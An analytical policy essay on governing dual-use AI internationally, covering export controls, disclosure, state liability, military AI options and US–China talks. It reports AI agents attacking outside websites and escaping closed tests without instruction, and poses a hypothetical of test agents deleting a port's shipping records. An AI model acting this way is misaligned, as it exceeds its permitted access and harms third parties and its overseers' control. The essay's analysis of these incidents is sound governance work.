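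On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

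Anthropic's tests suggest that the government overreacted, because every model the company tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The central difficulty with limits on hosted use is that a programmer checking for flaws and an attacker looking for a way in may type the same words, so a classifier strict enough to stop attacks will also block some legitimate work.

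AI developers can reduce dual-use risk by considering who the customer is as well as what they request. Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access. Glasswing's members are in the Specialized Access tier.

### One attack, two uses

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found a much faster attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

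No one was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed nobody. Anthropic told the designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the attack in July. The designers withdrew HAWK. Wetmore (2026), writing for a security company in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls this good news because the review process worked.

But the mathematics would have been just as useful to a spy agency. If HAWK had become a standard and an attacker had found the weakness first, they could have worked on forging signatures while everyone else still trusted them. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and $100,000 is a small sum for a state. Whether the attack helped defenders or attackers depended on who had the model, when they used it and whom they told.

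### Who should hear about a dangerous capability?

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. The NSA's late warning about EternalBlue gave Microsoft a chance to do this. There is no single manufacturer to warn about a dangerous AI capability, so one proposal for the US government, summarised by CFG, would put a coordinator between those who discover a capability and those who can defend against it.

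| Role | Who would fill it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Finder** | Developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers | Report evidence of the capability to the coordinator, and to the developer if it doesn't already know |
| **Coordinator** | Preferably a government office | Judge how urgent the report is and send it to the right defenders |
| **Defender** | Agencies responsible for the risk, AI companies, and firms such as DNA manufacturers and cloud providers | Check the evidence, secure the model and repair what it could attack |

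Suppose a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can break into the computers that run power grids. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result, the developer guards the weights more closely, and grid operators use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before a hostile state has a comparable model. Project Glasswing worked much the same way, except that Anthropic chose which defenders got access.

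Companies have reasons not to report dangerous capabilities. They may fear that officials will leak trade secrets, and some tests could be illegal, such as making a banned substance to check that a model's recipe works. If the definition of a dangerous capability is vague, some companies will send the coordinator many trivial reports and others will report nothing.

The United States has adopted part of this idea. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to give them early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. These promises are voluntary, and a clearinghouse for software flaws may not handle reports about what a model can do.

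Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. The technique behind the June shutdown would have scored low on the first measure. With such a scale, officials might have asked for a fix without shutting anything down.

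### Do these limits prevent accidents?

Access limits are mostly designed to prevent misuse. Under January's chip rule, an exporter must provide evidence about American supply, the buyer's security and the chips' specifications, but not about how carefully the buyer tests AI. Chip controls can still prevent some accidents by reducing the number of organisations that can train powerful agents.

Controls could also make a rival more reckless. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, the most dangerous competitor is slightly behind and can win only by being reckless. A policy that lets China buy good chips, but only half as many as American customers get, might keep Chinese developers in roughly that position. Nobody knows whether they are close enough for this to matter, so the possibility justifies watching for the effect but not abandoning the controls.

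When an accident reveals a fault, closed weights help because the developer can repair the only copy in use. If the weights are open, thousands of users may keep running the faulty version. But people who run their own copies can wait to see whether an update is faulty before installing it.

Limits on hosted use are least effective against accidents by approved users. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute would pass almost any test of trustworthiness, yet they ran the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026, and some of those agents used Mythos 5, the restricted model. Vetting checks a customer's intentions, but a well-meaning customer can still connect an agent to the open internet by mistake. Developers could also make access to unfiltered models conditional on isolated test environments and live monitoring.

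Disclosure could prevent accidents if it covered how models behave as well as what they can do. If a coordinator had passed on what OpenAI's staff noticed in May, other developers might have checked their own tests two months earlier.

### Countries without access

All of Glasswing's launch partners are American, but TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that access later grew to several hundred organisations worldwide. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes governments around the world demanding Mythos-like models to prepare for attackers who had them.

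Countries without access to a dual-use AI system still benefit from some of the work done with it. When a partner with access repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, a bank in Dhaka can install the patch as easily as one in Dallas. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger than before.

Software that only one country relies on is a bigger problem. Few people outside Ukraine had heard of the tax program M.E.Doc before NotPetya, and a group of American technology companies would have had little reason to check it. To check such software, local defenders need to use the model themselves or find somebody to do it for them.

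Defenders can also lose access they already have, as foreign defenders did when the June order cut them off along with everyone else. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its international partners. A foreign ministry choosing a model for its defences would therefore have reason to prefer an open-weight Chinese one, even if it is less capable and has weaker safeguards.

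The chip rules create a similar inequality. A Brazilian company now needs a licence to install advanced chips in São Paulo, while a qualifying company with American headquarters does not. If the licence takes too long, the Brazilian company may have to rent from the American one, and hospitals or banks that use its data centre would then depend on American policy for their defences too.

Governments can reduce this harm without giving everybody the most dangerous models. Anthropic sent advance copies of the HAWK attack to American officials and companies, but every country learned from the public announcement at the same time not to adopt the scheme. A coordinator could likewise send foreign defenders a warning and a fix while the model stays restricted. For software like M.E.Doc, the coordinator could have an approved tester run the model for the foreign government.

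## What states owe one another, and what they could agree

International law already requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries, and this may include a duty to warn them about a dangerous AI model. But nobody wrote these rules for AI, and a country harmed by another's AI accident would find it difficult to make a legal claim. States could agree on clearer rules, though so far the two leading AI powers have agreed to little beyond holding talks.

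### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another, if "the injury is established by clear and convincing evidence". The arbitrators awarded compensation and restricted how the smelter could operate.

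The no-harm rule extends this principle beyond fumes. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, traces it from the Trail Smelter case to a general duty of states not to knowingly let anyone use their territory to violate other states' rights. The rule requires reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, so a state that took sensible precautions has not broken it even if an accident happens.

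In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on the care states should take to prevent transboundary harm. They apply to lawful activities that could cause significant physical harm abroad, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster. The state where the activity takes place should require a permit, make sure somebody assesses the danger to other countries, and warn and consult those countries. It may withhold information that is vital to its national security. The articles have never become a treaty, so they bind states only where they match customary law, the practices that states already accept as obligatory.

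Treaties on particular technologies go further. Under the 1972 space liability convention, which Canada relied on after Cosmos 954 fell, a state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not careless. It must also pay if a private company launched the object from its territory. If the damage happens in space, the claimant has to prove fault.

States adopted the 1986 convention on early notification after Chernobyl. After a nuclear accident that might affect other countries, a state must immediately tell them what happened, when and where, even if a private company ran the reactor. This duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report those too. This is a useful precedent for AI, because most AI laws leave out military accidents entirely.

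### Who would pay for a failed model?

EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) describes two accidents that crossed borders. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. In late September, the BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to.

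A more harmful, hypothetical case makes the legal steps easier to follow. Suppose a company in country A is testing a model when the model's agents get onto the internet, break into country B's port authority and delete the shipping records. Ships wait for a week, and fruit rots in the containers.

Country B would first have to connect the accident to the government of country A. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does, unless the company was exercising official powers or acting under the state's instructions or control. But B could argue that A's government had failed to take care. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had hit British warships. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. B's claim would be more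 direct if a government body had run the test, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in July, because that body's actions would count as the state's.

Before the summer of 2026, A's government might have said that it could not have foreseen the danger because nobody expected agents to attack outsiders during a test. That excuse is much weaker now. The government could still plausibly say that it knew nothing about this particular test, since even OpenAI's managers did not understand what one of their teams had noticed in May. But Okwori argues that due diligence includes a duty to monitor for cyber harm. If courts accept this, a government could not escape responsibility by choosing not to monitor.

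B must then show that A's government took too little care, which is the weakest part of its claim. No treaty lists the precautions a state must require of AI developers. According to Just Security, international law only "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow the development of AI agents on their territory. A could point to its incident-reporting law and its voluntary testing scheme. B would reply that A should have required isolated test environments and live monitoring, but it would struggle to prove that most states require them.

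The agents' logs should make it fairly easy to trace the deleted records to the test. It would be harder to prove that better regulation would have prevented the accident, because the developer might not have complied. Causation would be much harder to establish if the company had published the model's weights, a user in country C had fine-tuned them, and the agents had run on rented computers in country D.

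The 2001 articles cover only physical consequences, so they might cover the rotten fruit but not the deleted records. The broader no-harm rule could cover both, but states disagree about how it applies to computer networks.

B might instead claim that A violated its sovereignty by interfering with a government function. EJIL: Talk! explains that this raises the question of whether a state can violate another's sovereignty unintentionally. B would also still face the problem of attributing the company's conduct to A.

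Even a strong claim needs a court or tribunal with jurisdiction to hear it, and a state can usually refuse to accept that jurisdiction. Canada agreed to arbitrate over the Trail smelter, but no state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe.

An AI treaty could remove some of these obstacles. If it copied the space convention, B would not have to prove carelessness, but the parties would have to decide which state is liable for a model that one country trained and another hosts. A treaty based on the notification convention would at least let B learn quickly whose agents were in its systems. A notification treaty seems easier to agree on, because a government admits less by giving a warning than by agreeing to pay for the damage.

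### Four options for military AI

Rules on compensation and warnings leave states free to keep building more dangerous systems. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. For technologies with great military value, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect voluntary professional norms and national standards to be too weak when a state could gain a decisive advantage by ignoring them. That leaves four options.

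| Option | Who could build the most powerful AI | How others would be held back | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-proliferation plus norms of use** | A few states | Export controls, with benefits in return | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **Verified limits** | Nobody, above an agreed limit | Inspections and monitoring of chips | None for a comparable military technology |
| **International monopoly** | One international body | The body's control of chips or other inputs | A failed American plan of 1946 |
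| **Hegemony** | One state or its companies | That state's lead | The brief American nuclear monopoly |

The strongest argument for non-proliferation plus norms of use is that states have done it before. A small club keeps the technology and agrees on how to use it, and other states get some of the benefits in return for not developing it. For AI, that could mean access to a hosted model without its weights. Club members do not have to open their programmes to inspection. Cheating by an outsider is also less alarming, because the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

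The main weakness of a non-proliferation club is that its members can go on racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be enough if the risks levelled off, as they partly did with nuclear weapons once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back. But if a more powerful AI system is always worth some extra danger, limiting the number of competitors only delays a disaster. The accidents of 2026 support this worry. The agents that attacked outsiders belonged to American companies and a British institute, and any such club would almost certainly include the United States and probably Britain.

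Verified limits would restrict the club members too, and could therefore address accidents during development, which non-proliferation mostly does not address. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement of this kind that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

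The difficulty is getting the great powers to agree. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When states banned biological weapons in 1972, for example, British analysts thought such weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences the same year, but withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

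They go too far, however, in suggesting that great powers have not accepted intrusive monitoring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how American and Soviet negotiators agreed under the START I treaty that each side's inspectors could stay at certain sites around the clock and examine any vehicle large enough to hide a banned item. That treaty limited the number of existing weapons, not research on better ones, so it is only a partial precedent for AI.

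Inspections also have a mixed record. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed violations afterwards. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would have to find a violation in time for other states to stop it. If a secret project could gain a decisive lead in four months and inspectors typically needed six to find one, they would usually be too late.

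An international monopoly would need less inspection than separate national programmes. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, concluded that inspectors could not keep nuclear energy peaceful if states ran their own programmes. It proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines. An AI version might control advanced chips. Nobody would then have to judge whether a particular state's training run was permitted, and the monopoly would have no rival to beat to a release.

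The main objection is that whoever controlled this body would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving the major powers digital keys, so that no training could start without their consent, or putting the data centres where any of them could destroy the equipment. Both would make the monopoly harder to abuse, but neither would do much for smaller countries. Better algorithms are also a problem for any system based on chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a rate for computer vision at which the computing power needed for a model halves every six months. If that rate held, a model would need about a thousandth as much after five years.

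Hegemony requires no agreement, because one state, or its companies, gets so far ahead that the others give up. This could end the race and the pressure it creates to cut corners. But nobody would have consented to the leader's power, and a state without serious rivals has little reason to worry about the harm its accidents do abroad. The United States did not try to rule the world during its few years as the only nuclear power, but Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever develops transformative AI.

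They consider non-proliferation the most feasible option but say it is too early to know which would work best. Verified limits are better suited to preventing spillover accidents, if states can make them work, because they apply to the developers most likely to cause a large accident. But a ceiling on training would not make a developer cut its tests off from the internet. Any of the four options would need safety rules for the AI it allowed.

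### Certifying countries for civilian AI

States have found it easier to set common rules for civilian technology. An airline can fly to the United States, for instance, only if American authorities accept its home country's safety oversight. GovAI's *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, called jurisdictional certification.

An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforced them. It would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Certified countries could then refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones, or to import products that relied on their AI. A government would therefore have a reason to restrain careless developers even if they harmed only foreigners, because tolerating them would put its whole AI industry's exports at risk.

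Certification would also strengthen the weakest part of country B's claim. If the standards required isolated tests and prompt incident reports, B could cite the standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

The proposal needs the United States, the European Union or another large market to join early, because losing access to a small one would matter little. Other countries could join later. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members. But certification would not stop a race in military AI, because an inspector could find that a country supervises its companies well without ever learning what its defence ministry is training.

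### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn think AI governance should not copy nuclear governance at all. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they base their argument on differences between the two technologies.

Nuclear physics matters to international politics mainly because of one weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has uses almost everywhere, most of them commercial. A nuclear programme also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace them. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms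 a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" would rather improve existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. They worry that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" would take time from more practical work.

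*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the opposite view and looks for ways to assure governments that nobody is secretly running unsafe frontier training. Supporters of this view can reply that control need not be permanent or cover all AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. They think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than that of earlier transformative technologies. Even if this advantage lasts only a few years, governments could use the time to agree on safety rules for the largest developers.

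The better reply is that nuclear governance does more than stop the spread of weapons. The 1986 convention helps countries respond to accidents such as Chernobyl, which involved no weapon, and it would do so even if anybody could buy uranium. Horowitz and Kahn therefore have a strong case against expecting export controls to keep AI in a few hands for decades, but a weak one against borrowing nuclear rules on accidents. On civilian AI, they are closer to their opponents than the argument suggests, because Trager and colleagues also use aviation as a model.

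### Keeping a rival safe

States can also reduce accidents by helping each other with safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing the designs served American interests, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too.

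*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that whether nuclear powers share nuclear safety and security technology with each other depends partly on how complicated the technology is. Early permissive action links were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing how their weapons worked. More complicated systems require experts from both countries to work closely together, which takes trust. In the 1990s the United States decided not to share the technology with China, partly for fear of giving away weapons secrets.

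Trust between experts takes years to build and is easy to lose. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed the official cooperation. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that talks between specialists now may make cooperation possible later.

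AI safety methods are harder to share than early permissive action links because they often make a model more capable as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and also much more useful, so a rival might use a shared safety method to catch up. Competitors may also deploy sooner when the technology is safer, as the race models showed.

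Bucknall and colleagues also consider the danger that cooperation could expose secrets or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. They judge research on verification and shared safety procedures less risky than shared infrastructure or joint tests of models. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used need not help anyone build a better model. But developing the method together might reveal weaknesses in each side's hardware.

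RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead. For example, a warning that agents were breaking out of closed tests would not show a rival how to train those agents.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and, in exchange, the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

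In each round of their model, two states choose whether to do research. In the main example, doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. It also risks accidents, which lower each state's payoff by 0.25 on average, whichever state did the research. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. After that, the winner gains 1 in every round and the loser loses 4.

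Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state earns 0.9 a round from each discovery that only it has, and 0.45 from each that both states have. If the leader has made ten discoveries and the laggard has eight of them, the leader earns 5.4 a round (8 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9) and the laggard 3.6.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard saves the cost of research, and the average harm each state suffers from accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25 a round, because only one of them tries out new technology. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

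In this example, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. The pact would also fail at every gap if the penalty for losing the race were 1 a round instead of 4, because the leader would have less to fear from a race and would not share.

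The leader could offer the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge, but money sometimes fails where knowledge would work. A laggard that accepts money and stops research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the offer. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race.

Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can sometimes survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The laggard would have to pay for that research, and an accident would reveal it.

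The model leaves out people who live in neither state. They would benefit from the pact too, since fewer accidents happen when only one state is experimenting. But nothing in the pact restrains the leader, which keeps taking risks until it reaches transformative AI. The laggard also has to accept that it will lose. China's declared aim is to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it would probably demand more than last year's discoveries. Nobody knows how to measure a gap of two discoveries between real countries.

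The evidence is mixed on whether sharing civilian nuclear technology helps limit the spread of weapons. Many states without nuclear weapons refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it guaranteed them civilian technology, and only nine countries have the bomb today, although about 40 could build one. Yet Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of the studies they cite also found that signing the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. So sharing seems safest when the recipient must make a commitment that others can check. That condition would be hard to meet for AI, because the shared knowledge could help build the forbidden system and inspectors might struggle to notice.

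### Where diplomacy stands

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Much of this work would have to be on verification, which is a sensible place to start because a state that cannot check on its rival has little reason to promise anything.

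Governments have been more cautious. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Accounts of that meeting differ in content and reliability.

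| Date | What the two countries are said to have agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Official written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
| **September 2026** | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | American announcement |
| **November 2026** | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
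| **November 2026** | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account |
| **November 2026** | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

Catherine Thorbecke reported Trump's remarks and China's account in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent's version would be the most important if it were binding, because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government could easily hold the other to it, and the two might not mean the same thing by human involvement, since even an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision.

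The 2024 commitment is easy to overstate. The White House mentioned only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still let AI analyse the warnings a president sees. Bucknall and colleagues describe the commitment as including an agreement not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control.

The incident channel is the most promising of these steps for spillover accidents, because neither side would have to give up any capability. To do for AI what the 1986 convention does for reactors, it would need an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a rule that covers military systems.

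The channel would also depend on what each government knows. OpenAI took 11 days to realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so Washington could not have warned anyone during that time. But if the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could have used the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate, and Washington could have told American developers to check their tests.
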